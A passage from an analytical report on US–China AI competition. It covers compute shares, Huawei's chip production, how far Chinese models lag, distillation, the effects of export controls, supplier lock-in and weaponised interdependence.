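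China's security services are also paying attention. That same month, David Cowhig published a translation of a text from the state security authorities on AI and national security. In *Preventing AI Doomsday?*, Cowhig (2026) nevertheless sees Chinese leaders as mainly interested in how AI can help build the kind of country the Communist Party wants. He dismisses Silicon Valley's talk of doomsday as a distraction.

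On this evidence, Beijing is still mostly in a different contest, but it wouldn't have to start from nothing if it decided to pursue AGI. The Chinese effort that most resembles a Manhattan Project is the drive to build a largely self-sufficient chip industry, a comparison Chan makes. The latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign controls. Factories, hospitals and the army could all use the resulting chips, and so could a developer trying to build AGI. If China gets enough of them, its leaders can put off deciding whether to race for AGI.

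## Whether export controls keep China behind

China is far from having enough chips for that. Since 2022 it has fallen further behind the United States in data-centre spending, but it has also expanded its chip industry and kept its best models within 14 months of the American ones. Supporters and critics of the controls can each cite part of this record.

### The gap in compute

Estimates of China's share of world AI compute differ mainly in which chips they count. The newest, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), uses customs records to estimate that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself.

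Chinese companies legally own less than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts their share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, smaller than in earlier years and smaller than that of any one of the largest American cloud companies. This count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates the equivalent of about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, roughly an eighth of the world's compute. The H100 is an accelerator from 2022 that analysts use as a common unit. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100s.

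Epoch calculated the older shares of 75% and 15%, from April 2025, differently, so comparing them with the newer ones doesn't show that China's share has fallen by a third. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that Epoch's data on Chinese computing clusters cover only verified systems and are a lower bound. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, about a third of all the compute there, but the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

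Even the most generous of these estimates leaves the United States with several times as much compute as China, and the gap is probably growing. The United States spent five times as much as China on data centres in 2023 and ten times as much in 2025. Chinese companies that buy Huawei's chips also get less compute for their money. By Epoch's rough price estimates, Nvidia's B300 can do 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar as Huawei's best chip of 2026.

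Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, cost $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Whether China can close the gap with its own chips depends mostly on Huawei. SMIC makes the logic dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators on the same 7-nanometre lines as Huawei's phone processors, so Ascend output depends on how much of that capacity goes to AI chips and on the yield, the share of dies that work.

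Rhodium Group estimates that China could make enough dies for about 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 if yields are very poor and these chips get a quarter of the capacity. With half the capacity and a 50% yield, it could make enough for more than 6 million, about five times as many. Doubling the share of capacity doubles output, so the yield must be about 2.5 times higher to explain the rest of the increase. This implies a yield of about 20% in the worst case.

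| Ascend chips possible in 2027 | 20% yield | 50% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of 7 nm capacity | 1.2 million | 3 million |
| 50% of 7 nm capacity | 2.4 million | 6 million |

Huawei can raise its yield by making smaller dies. A defect ruins the die it falls on, and larger dies are more likely to have one, so the yield drops exponentially as the area grows. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. Its successor, the 950, has two of about 400. If a factory gets 20% good dies at the larger size, it should get about 38% at the smaller one. But each chip then has less silicon to calculate with.

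Memory limits output more than logic dies do. In a September 2026 study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI expects the company to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, only 240,000 of them with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 probably use slower memory, so they suit fewer tasks. The remaining 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out during the year. Even if Huawei had dies for 6 million chips in 2027, it would have far too little Chinese HBM for them.

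Counting chips also makes Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is. Rhodium Group's best case for Huawei is 6 million chips, the same as the number of Blackwell accelerators Nvidia shipped in the year to the third quarter of 2025. But Epoch calculates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's total of 23 million H100 equivalents. At the same performance per chip, 6 million Huawei chips would equal about 3.5 million H100s, or 15% of Nvidia's 2026 output.

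China's memory makers are expanding quickly. Epoch uses an estimate from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis that ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) could increase its production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and by 2028 it would have only 11 times as much. But over the same two years, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Epoch therefore expects Huawei's output with Chinese HBM to stay at around 1% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s, still fewer than Nvidia is making in 2026.

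Huawei's position is somewhat better for work that depends on memory speed, such as generating answers for users, where its output would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028. Huawei also connects thousands of chips in one system to make up for weak individual chips, but Epoch finds too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that this cancels the disadvantage. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports a claim by one of the company's executives that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, but the production estimates don't support it.

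### How far behind the models are

China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in chips. The models' lag in US government evaluations in 2026 is in the middle of the 3-to-14-month range that Epoch's index has shown since 2023.

CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI used a method from school examinations that gives each model an ability score θ and each question a difficulty score δ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). CAISI then found the scores that best fit the results. V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

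On CAISI's scale for these scores, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4's.

The result depends heavily on the choice of tests. V4 looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report. It did well on CAISI's mathematics tests, scoring 97% on one where GPT-5.5 scored 100%. But on an unpublished test CAISI used, in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Unpublished tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train their models on the questions. There is reason for some caution about CAISI's findings because it belongs to the same department that runs the export controls, but it committed to its set of tests before it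 had the results.

Chinese models released later in 2026 were somewhat closer. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, was similar to an American model released about half a year earlier, in December 2025. In July, a public ranking of text models placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 above Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed.

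A week later, government testers found that Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at carrying out cyberattacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. The testers also gave the models 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could take over the target, and Kimi K3 managed none.

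The lag in cyber capabilities had been getting shorter. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models, compared with 6 to 10 months for leading open-weight models through most of 2025. Chinese models seem to be closest on familiar tests and users' preferences, and further behind on long tasks with many steps, which matter more if the aim is to automate AI research.

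### Why the models are closer than the chips

Part of the explanation is that extra compute brings diminishing returns. In Amodei's illustration, ten times the compute adds 20 points to a model's score. Five times the compute would then add 14 points, so going from five times to ten adds only 6. If the cost of a given capability also falls fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, doubling the American advantage in this way adds about six months to China's lag.

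By the same arithmetic, a tenfold compute advantage should leave China about 20 months behind, but the actual lag has been much shorter. National totals probably exaggerate the difference in how much compute goes into a single model. American companies use a lot of their compute to serve customers, while a Chinese developer that wants to stay close needs only enough for one very good model.

Chinese developers have also learned to do more with each chip. Kimi K3 uses a technique called Attention Residuals that reportedly makes training about 25% more efficient, for less than 2% more compute. American developers can copy published methods like this one and have more chips to use them on, so efficiency alone is unlikely to close the gap.

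Chinese companies have also used American chips despite the controls. The first controls still let Nvidia sell China the H800, a chip it had adapted to comply with them, and DeepSeek used H800s for the models that caused alarm in January 2025. Chinese companies have since rented American chips in other countries, and some have used smuggled ones.

Chinese developers have also relied on distillation, training their models on American models' answers, as Chan describes. This gives them some of the benefit of a rival's training run at a fraction of the cost. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Rhodium Group is more cautious, and thinks the extent of this dependence will remain hard to assess until governments can see who is renting the chips and who is distilling the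 models.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results on cyberattacks. That is plausible because the public versions of the leading American models have safeguards against helping with such attacks, so a developer who trained on their answers would find few good examples to learn from.

### What Chinese developers say

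Chinese developers say they need more compute. In early 2026, Alibaba and Zhipu both acknowledged that they were behind and cited a shortage of compute as a key reason. In May, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the largest American models already had 800 billion active parameters, which are the parameters a model uses to process each piece of text. He reportedly added that Chinese developers were stuck at tens of billions and were "far from being able to train" anything that large.

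Liang also blamed the chip shortage for China's disadvantages in talent and applications. A company with few chips runs fewer experiments, so its researchers learn less, and the best ones prefer to work where they can try more ideas. Liang was speaking to investors, who might be more willing to pay for chips if they thought chips were the main problem. But his account agrees with what his competitors have said and is not an obvious way to promote DeepSeek.

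According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

V4, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, may have been a step forward. DeepSeek had optimised it for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that these chips had been used for some of the training. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" covers both the expensive first stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words or parts of words, and cheaper stages that refine it. Huawei didn't say which stage its chips were used for. V4 is therefore weak evidence that a Chinese developer can train a leading model from scratch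 on Chinese chips.

The November 2026 rule on remote access threatens the compute that these companies rent abroad. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

Longer gaps between releases would increase the average lag even if each new model came out as close to the American frontier as the last. With a release every six months, Moonshot's newest model is three months old on average. With a release every 12 months, it would be six months old on average, so the average lag would grow by three months and the lag just before a new release by six. With less compute, each model would probably also be weaker when it came out. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat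 as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months. If that means the total lag, it is only slightly longer than the lag CAISI measured in April.

### Chinese tools and memory

The longer-term effect of the controls depends on how quickly Chinese companies can replace foreign suppliers, and in AI servers they are doing so fast. TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of the Chinese market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). Chinese chip companies would have 56%, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would make up the rest.

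Chinese companies have only about a quarter of the Chinese market for chipmaking tools. If all Chinese suppliers grew 36% a year and all foreign suppliers shrank 3% a year, as the five largest on each side have, Chinese companies would have half the market in a little over three years. Excluding lithography, Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, overtook both Tokyo Electron and KLA in China at the end of 2025.

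There are two reasons to distrust that projection. Foreign toolmakers' sales in China surged in 2023 and early 2024, so the later decline starts from an unusually high point. Some tools are also harder for China's factories to replace than others. Naura makes nearly every kind except lithography machines, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. A factory could therefore buy most of its equipment from Chinese companies and still be unable to make better chips.

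Chinese memory makers have come further. In 2015, China depended completely on foreign memory. CXMT's share of world capacity for DRAM, the working memory in computers, has risen from 10% in 2024 to more than 16%, and its products are two to three years behind the best. YMTC had 13% of the world market for NAND, the memory used for storage, in early 2026, even though the US Commerce Department blacklisted it in 2022. Rhodium Group notes that both companies' factories still depend on foreign tools, though YMTC's depend on them less. Despite their growing market share, the companies might not be able to keep producing if foreign toolmakers withdrew.

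### What would have happened without the controls

Measuring the effect of the controls requires knowing how China would have developed without them. The effect on compute is the easiest to judge, because Chinese companies would almost certainly have more of it. Even after Washington relaxed its policy in December 2025, the Commerce Department approved only about a quarter of the chips that American companies asked to send to Chinese companies.

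The controls explain only part of the gap. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so they would probably have spent less on chips even without the controls. Beijing also seems to have discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H200, so some of China's shortage is its own government's choice, though Beijing might have chosen differently if Washington had never restricted the supply.

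It is harder to say how much the controls helped the Chinese chip industry. Huawei released its software for AI chips in 2018, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chip production began years before the current AI boom. That boom has helped CXMT for reasons unrelated to export controls. When the three big foreign memory makers moved capacity to HBM, ordinary DRAM became scarce, and CXMT earned much more from selling it.

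Older chips offer a rough comparison, because the controls mostly don't cover them. China's share of world production of these "legacy" chips rose from about 17% in 2015 to 32% in 2023 and 40% in 2025. Subsidies and domestic demand can evidently make a Chinese chip industry grow fast without an American ban. But the share grew by about two percentage points a year before 2023 and four a year afterwards. The controls may have helped cause this faster growth by pushing investment from advanced chips into older ones. If so, legacy chips don't show what would have happened without the controls.

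Nvidia's H20 chip provides more direct evidence. According to Epoch AI, when Washington tightened controls on the chip in 2025, official exports to China paused and Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of new AI computing power. In this case, the restriction clearly gave Huawei a larger share of its home market.

A larger market share doesn't necessarily mean Huawei will make more chips, though. IFP argues that Huawei can't meet the demand it already has, because controls on chipmaking tools limit its production, and that Beijing would create demand for Huawei's chips whatever American companies sold. McGuire also argues for keeping the controls in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. If they are right, controls on chips reduce China's compute now and do little to increase Huawei's output. The objection is that customers also bring Huawei revenue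 and engineers who find faults in its software. Those may matter more in the 2030s, when memory is less scarce.

A study of software comes closest to separating the effects of American policy from other trends. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) counted how often developers "forked" open code for language models, or copied it in order to modify it, around major American policy decisions. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per Chinese project and 0.012 per American one, and the difference was largest around export controls on advanced chips. After 2022, Chinese researchers also focused more on methods that save compute.

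Comparing the two countries helps rule out worldwide trends, such as general excitement about AI, but not causes particular to China, where the government was promoting open-source software before October 2022. Jin and colleagues claim only an association. They measured developers' activity, which may have little to do with how far Chinese models lag.

The rule on remote access could provide a better test, because it removes a large source of compute on a known date. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, supporters of controls will have a stronger case than they have now. But American AI companies are also cracking down on distillation, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* reports. With both happening at once, it will be difficult to tell how much of any new delay comes from losing compute rather than from losing American models' outputs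 to train on.

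## Whether selling chips abroad spreads American models and services

Chinese developers trained many of the models that worry US officials on American chips. Supporters of export controls see this as a reason to stop selling. It is equally a problem for officials who want to win the AI race by exporting, because their argument depends on chip sales leading to more American business. Customers are supposed to learn Nvidia's software, build on American models and end up with systems that are too expensive to replace. China bought American chips for long enough to test this argument. It provided 26% of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, according to Adamson, Khan and colleagues in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025).

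### From chips to models

The early steps in the argument are well supported. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese developers used American hardware to train 100 of the 103 AI models they created in 2024. Huawei's chips were a poor alternative because their software often malfunctions and is hard to fix, especially in large clusters.

Chinese developers used American hardware to build their own models, which now compete with American ones, so selling chips abroad doesn't necessarily spread American models. China is a harsh test, though, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there, and chip sales could not have made Chinese companies their customers.

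In countries where customers can choose freely, buying chips may make them less likely to use an American model. A Brazilian bank that wants the best model from OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't need to buy chips, because it can use the model over the internet. A bank that does buy chips probably wants to run a model on its own premises, for privacy or to adapt it. It then needs an open-weight model, and most of the best ones are Chinese. AI Frontiers reports that many users of Chinese open models are Western companies running them on American chips.

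Chinese developers can also use chips sold to other countries. ByteDance and Alibaba have rented many American chips in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The licence rule of November 2026 is meant to restrict such rentals, which is in effect an admission that chip sales alone did not spread American AI.

The same Nvidia chips can run both American and Chinese open-weight models, so a better American model might do more for American market share than another shipment of chips. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* points to GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, as a sign that the United States could again have the smartest open models in 2026, though with far fewer users than the Chinese ones.

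### What downloads measure

The usual evidence that Chinese models are spreading is their 41% share of Hugging Face downloads in 2025, against 31% for American models. Rhodium Group counts more than 2 billion downloads of Chinese models and about 1.6 billion of American ones. Most of the Chinese downloads were of Alibaba's Qwen models, which had more than 1.4 billion. DeepSeek's models had another 484 million, bringing the two developers' share to roughly nine tenths of the Chinese total. Newer developers such as Moonshot and Zhipu had far fewer downloads.

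The shares depend on the counting method. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* counts only downloads in a model's first year and gives China 44.2% and the United States 27.9%. Both methods put China ahead. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and had widened the gap by March 2026.

Downloads are still a crude measure of use. A software company whose automated tests fetch a small model a thousand times can add a thousand downloads, while a hospital that downloads a model once and uses it every day for a year adds one. Hugging Face (2026) acknowledges that automated systems inflate the figures for small models, and the median model people download has only 406 million parameters, a tiny fraction the size of a leading model. The count also leaves out the strongest models from OpenAI,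 Anthropic and Google, because nobody can download them.

Making a derivative, a new model built by modifying an existing one, takes more commitment than downloading a model. Qwen has more than 113,000 derivatives, and Alibaba's models have more than Google's and Meta's combined. But by August 2026, 85.6% of the models on Hugging Face had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026). Many of those derivatives are therefore probably experiments that few people use.

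Low prices explain much of the appeal of Chinese models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which low prices and open weights attract users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. Supporters of American exports hope for a similar "flywheel", and it has worked for Chinese developers even though their models mostly run on someone else's chips. By August 2026, American companies were also starting to use Chinese models, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*.

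Revenue gives the opposite ranking, since OpenAI and Anthropic together earn far more from AI than the leading Chinese firms. Customers who run an open-weight model on their own servers may pay its developer nothing, so some Chinese developers now use licences that require large commercial users to negotiate terms. Rhodium Group warns that making models less open may also make them less attractive abroad. American companies are therefore well ahead in the market share that pays for research, but they gained it by selling access to better models, not by supplying chips to foreign data centres.

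### Why an AI chip is not like a 5G base station

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, defends the export strategy by citing Huawei's success selling 5G networks. AI Frontiers objects that AI chips and 5G networks work differently. Huawei's 5G equipment runs on Huawei's software, so a phone company that buys the equipment has to take the software too. It then depends on Huawei for updates and usually for network extensions.

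An accelerator is not tied to a particular model. The owner of a data centre loads a model's parameters into the chip's memory, and the chip does the arithmetic regardless of who trained the model. CUDA, the Nvidia software between the model and the chip, runs both Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

The history of 5G does support Kratsios on one point. Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE can supply almost every part of a network, and they offer governments complete packages, often with subsidies. Rhodium Group also stresses that the two companies were favoured at home before they expanded abroad. In the late 2000s Beijing reportedly told Chinese phone companies to reserve at least 70% of their 4G equipment purchases for Huawei and ZTE, and for 5G the quota rose above 90%. Cheap state finance and diplomatic support then helped the two companies sell abroad. An American government that wanted to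 copy this would offer packages and loans, as the exports programme does. But a contract would have to tie the model to the chip, because the technology doesn't.

Britain's removal of Huawei's 5G equipment gives some idea of what real technical lock-in costs. The Foundation for American Innovation cites a cost of $650 million over seven years, which the government was willing to pay. That is about $93 million a year, or roughly $10 in total per person in the country.

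A country that wanted to leave Nvidia could switch without tearing anything out, because accelerators become obsolete within a few years, but it would struggle to find another supplier. Britain could turn to European suppliers, whereas Huawei can't yet make enough AI chips for China. Huawei has reportedly tried to arrange small exports to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but Rhodium Group finds that these efforts petered out under the threat of American retaliation. Nvidia's foreign customers may therefore stay mainly because they lack an alternative. If so, their loyalty would weaken as soon as Huawei had chips to spare.

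### What it costs to change supplier

How hard it is to leave an American supplier depends on what the customer bought.

| Layer | What the customer has to change | What makes leaving easier |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and CUDA | Code tuned by hand for Nvidia's chips, and the tests that go with it | PyTorch runs on several makers' chips, and old chips need replacing anyway |
| Cloud contracts | Where data is stored, security settings, and programs that use one provider's own tools | Contracts expire, and a customer can split its work between providers |
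| Models reached over the internet | Where requests go, how instructions are worded, and checks on the answers | Many companies already run several models side by side |
| Applications | Records, staff habits and connections to other software | Standard formats for exporting data, where they exist |

Models are the easiest layer for customers to switch, and Rhodium Group doubts that anyone can lock customers in with them. Applications and cloud services are harder to leave, and American companies are strong in both, but neither depends much on selling accelerators abroad. A company that uses Salesforce would find it hard to leave whether or not Salesforce's servers used Nvidia chips.

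Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange, shows how quickly a firm can change its model supplier. It began sending its engineers' requests by default to cheaper Chinese open-weight models, including Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi 2.7. For some jobs, a more expensive frontier model writes the plan and a cheaper one carries it out. Together with other savings, this nearly halved Coinbase's AI spending while its developers rapidly increased their use of tokens, the units of text that companies usually pay for.

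If Coinbase's usage had only doubled while its bill halved, its average price per token would have fallen by three quarters. If the Chinese models cost a tenth as much as the American ones, Coinbase could achieve that by sending them five sixths of its tokens and keeping the hardest sixth on the American models. It could switch back by changing a default setting, so it is no more locked in to Zhipu and Moonshot than it was to the American developers.

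DeepSeek had a much harder time changing chips. It had to adapt its code and keep Huawei's chips working together for an entire training run, which it never managed with R2. Cost is also an obstacle, since Huawei's chips give much less computing power for the money.

Running a finished model is less demanding than training one, because a failed chip interrupts some users' requests but doesn't endanger weeks of training. DeepSeek has therefore kept training on American chips while adapting its models to run on Chinese ones, according to Just Security. Huawei is also trying to make Nvidia's CUDA software work with other companies' chips. CNAS (2025) concludes that selling chips cannot lock China into using American technology.

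Some Chinese companies say they have now moved training to Chinese chips as well. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* mentions a Zhipu model built with Huawei's Ascend chips. Meituan, a food-delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, though Cunningham leaves open whether the claim is technically plausible. These companies had unusually strong reasons to accept the trouble of switching, since the US government might cut off their supply and the Chinese government wanted them to buy Chinese chips. Developers in Brazil or India have neither reason, so CUDA probably retains customers there better than it has in China.

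### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Nvidia's decline in China looks like the strongest evidence that export controls give away customers. Jensen Huang said in a 2026 interview that the company had "about 95% market share" there before the controls (quoted in ABC News, *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall*, 2026). The market research firm IDC put Nvidia's share at 34% and Huawei's at 28% in the first half of 2026 (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026).

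The two Nvidia figures may not measure the same thing. IDC counted chips shipped, and Huang didn't say whether the 95% referred to chips or money. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 notes in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) that IDC also didn't specify which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included advanced chips such as the B200 and B300.

Estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market vary widely. For 2025, the brokerage Bernstein put it at about 40% and IDC at 55%, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. TrendForce gave all foreign suppliers combined only 34% of the Chinese AI server market that year. Comparing IDC's figures only with each other is safer, and they still show a large, rapid fall, from 55% to 34%.

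IDC's shipment figures also suggest that Chinese suppliers filled the gap Nvidia left without giving their customers many more chips overall. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, down 44%, which implies a drop of about 530,000 from about 1.2 million a year earlier. Huawei's shipments rose from more than 300,000 to 572,000, a gain equal to at most about half of Nvidia's loss. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. The whole market was about 2 million chips in six months, the same pace as in 2025, when it was 4 million for the year.

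American controls account for part of the fall, since Washington has approved only about a quarter of the requested exports. IDC also says the restrictions have limited Nvidia's supply.

Beijing accounts for another part. In 2025 Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, two weaker chips that Nvidia was still offering there. Chinese companies also need approval to import Nvidia chips that Washington allows, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). By the time Trump agreed to H200 sales, Beijing was encouraging companies to use domestic chips. Adamson and colleagues had predicted that Chinese restrictions would be short-lived or limited because China couldn't meet its own demand for chips. Beijing later approved some H200 imports, but none had arrived by April 2026.

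Chinese customers seem to have preferred Nvidia's chips. The 3.4 million chips in the export requests would have met most of a year's demand at the 2025 rate, and smugglers wouldn't take the risk if Chinese companies were happy with Huawei. That preference may be changing, since some analysts consider Huawei's Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to the H200. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the controls made Chinese companies more willing to adopt domestic processors.

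Nobody can divide the 21 points Nvidia lost precisely among these causes, partly because they reinforced one another. Beijing would have found it harder to steer companies away from Nvidia if they had trusted it as a supplier. But even if Washington lifted its controls, Nvidia would still need Beijing's permission to win the customers back. Huang leaves this out when he complains that the controls handed a $50 billion market to Huawei.

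Nvidia lost market share despite CUDA once both governments were pushing customers away. CUDA may still have helped Nvidia in the most demanding work. Li (July 2026) reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Nvidia kept its lead in training the most advanced models, where DeepSeek had found it difficult to switch from Nvidia.

### Whether lost sales cut American research

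Losing Chinese customers would matter for the technological contest if it left American companies with less to spend on developing their next chips. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) predicts that it would, and concludes that Washington should keep chip controls to a minimum. Because its model assumes that lower sales lead to less research and fewer jobs, what companies did after losing sales is more useful evidence.

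The best evidence that export controls harm American suppliers comes from *The Cost of Export Controls on Firms*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues. After Washington barred them from selling certain technologies to selected Chinese firms, the suppliers stopped those sales, as intended, but struggled to find new customers at home or in friendly countries. Their combined market value fell by $130 billion, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing also declined.

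The $130 billion is a fall in market value, which reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, so it is much larger than the sales lost in any one year. A company whose value falls may also protect its research budget by cutting other spending.

CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* examined the 30 companies that made up the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock index of large chip companies, in September 2024. It measured innovation mainly by research spending and patents, and found no effect from the recent controls. CSIS had been more worried in *Collateral Damage*, which relied on the New York Fed's work because no other prominent study had yet estimated the cost.

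The two findings are compatible. Large chip companies could lose sales in China and still raise their research budgets if demand was booming elsewhere, as it was for AI chips. But the CSIS result doesn't rule out that they would have spent more with the lost Chinese revenue. It also comes only two years after the October 2022 controls, and research that a company cancelled in 2023 might not reduce its patent count until much later. Smaller suppliers, which have fewer other customers, could have suffered without affecting an index of large companies.

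How much revenue Nvidia loses without China depends mostly on whether it can sell the same chips to someone else. Suppose its suppliers can make only eight chips, and American companies and their allies want all eight. Selling four to China then doesn't increase total sales, and it leaves only four for everyone else. If the suppliers can make four more, the Chinese sales bring in extra revenue. The H200 rule requires exporters to certify that American customers have enough supply because Washington wants to allow only sales that come from such extra capacity.

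Adamson and colleagues estimated the effects of exporting the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia wanted to sell in China. In their cautious scenario with expandable supply, China would provide 22% of Nvidia's revenue in 2026. But the United States would acquire only 4 times as much computing power as China that year, compared with 31 times as much under a ban with no smuggling. The sales would give Nvidia more money for research, but they would also give Chinese developers far more compute to train competing models.

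While AI chips are scarce, Nvidia can replace a lost Chinese order fairly easily. If production catches up with demand, a lost customer would mean lost revenue, and Huawei would already have had several years to improve its chips with that customer's money.

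## Whether dependence on American supply gives lasting leverage

Foreign customers matter to Washington for leverage as well as revenue. If a country's banks, hospitals and army depend on American chips, its government may give way in another dispute rather than risk losing its supply. A large market share doesn't guarantee this leverage, because customers who feel threatened may be able to buy from someone else.

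### Power at the hub of a network

In *Weaponised interdependence* (2019), the best-known account of this kind of power, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that globalisation often concentrates power, although many scholars had expected it to spread power because countries that trade with each other can also hurt each other. Their explanation is that networks grow unevenly. A bank that wants to send money abroad joins the messaging system that most other banks already use, which makes that system more attractive to the next bank. Eventually most of the traffic passes through a few hubs.

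Companies built these hubs to save money, but a government with legal authority over one can use it against other countries. It can watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Governments have used SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative through which banks arrange international payments, in both ways. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained its records to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

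A state also needs institutions that can exploit its position. American intelligence agencies collected vast amounts of internet data because so much of it passed through American companies, but the US government had no legal means of making those companies cut other countries off. It does have the legal means to make companies cut off other countries' supply of AI chips, through the Commerce Department's licences and the foreign direct product rule.

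A cutoff would hurt customers that own their chips only gradually, as the chips became obsolete, but customers that rent chips in an American data centre could lose access in a day. Anyone who uses a model on American servers could lose access just as quickly, as happened in June 2026 when the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models for almost three weeks.

Farrell and Newman expected such power to provoke a reaction. In 2018 the US government barred American companies from supplying ZTE, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, and nearly put it out of business. The ban appears to have made the Chinese government reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Russia began looking for other ways to make payments after Western governments threatened to cut it off from SWIFT in 2014, and Vladimir Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". On this account, countries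 stay in a network only while they would be worse off leaving.

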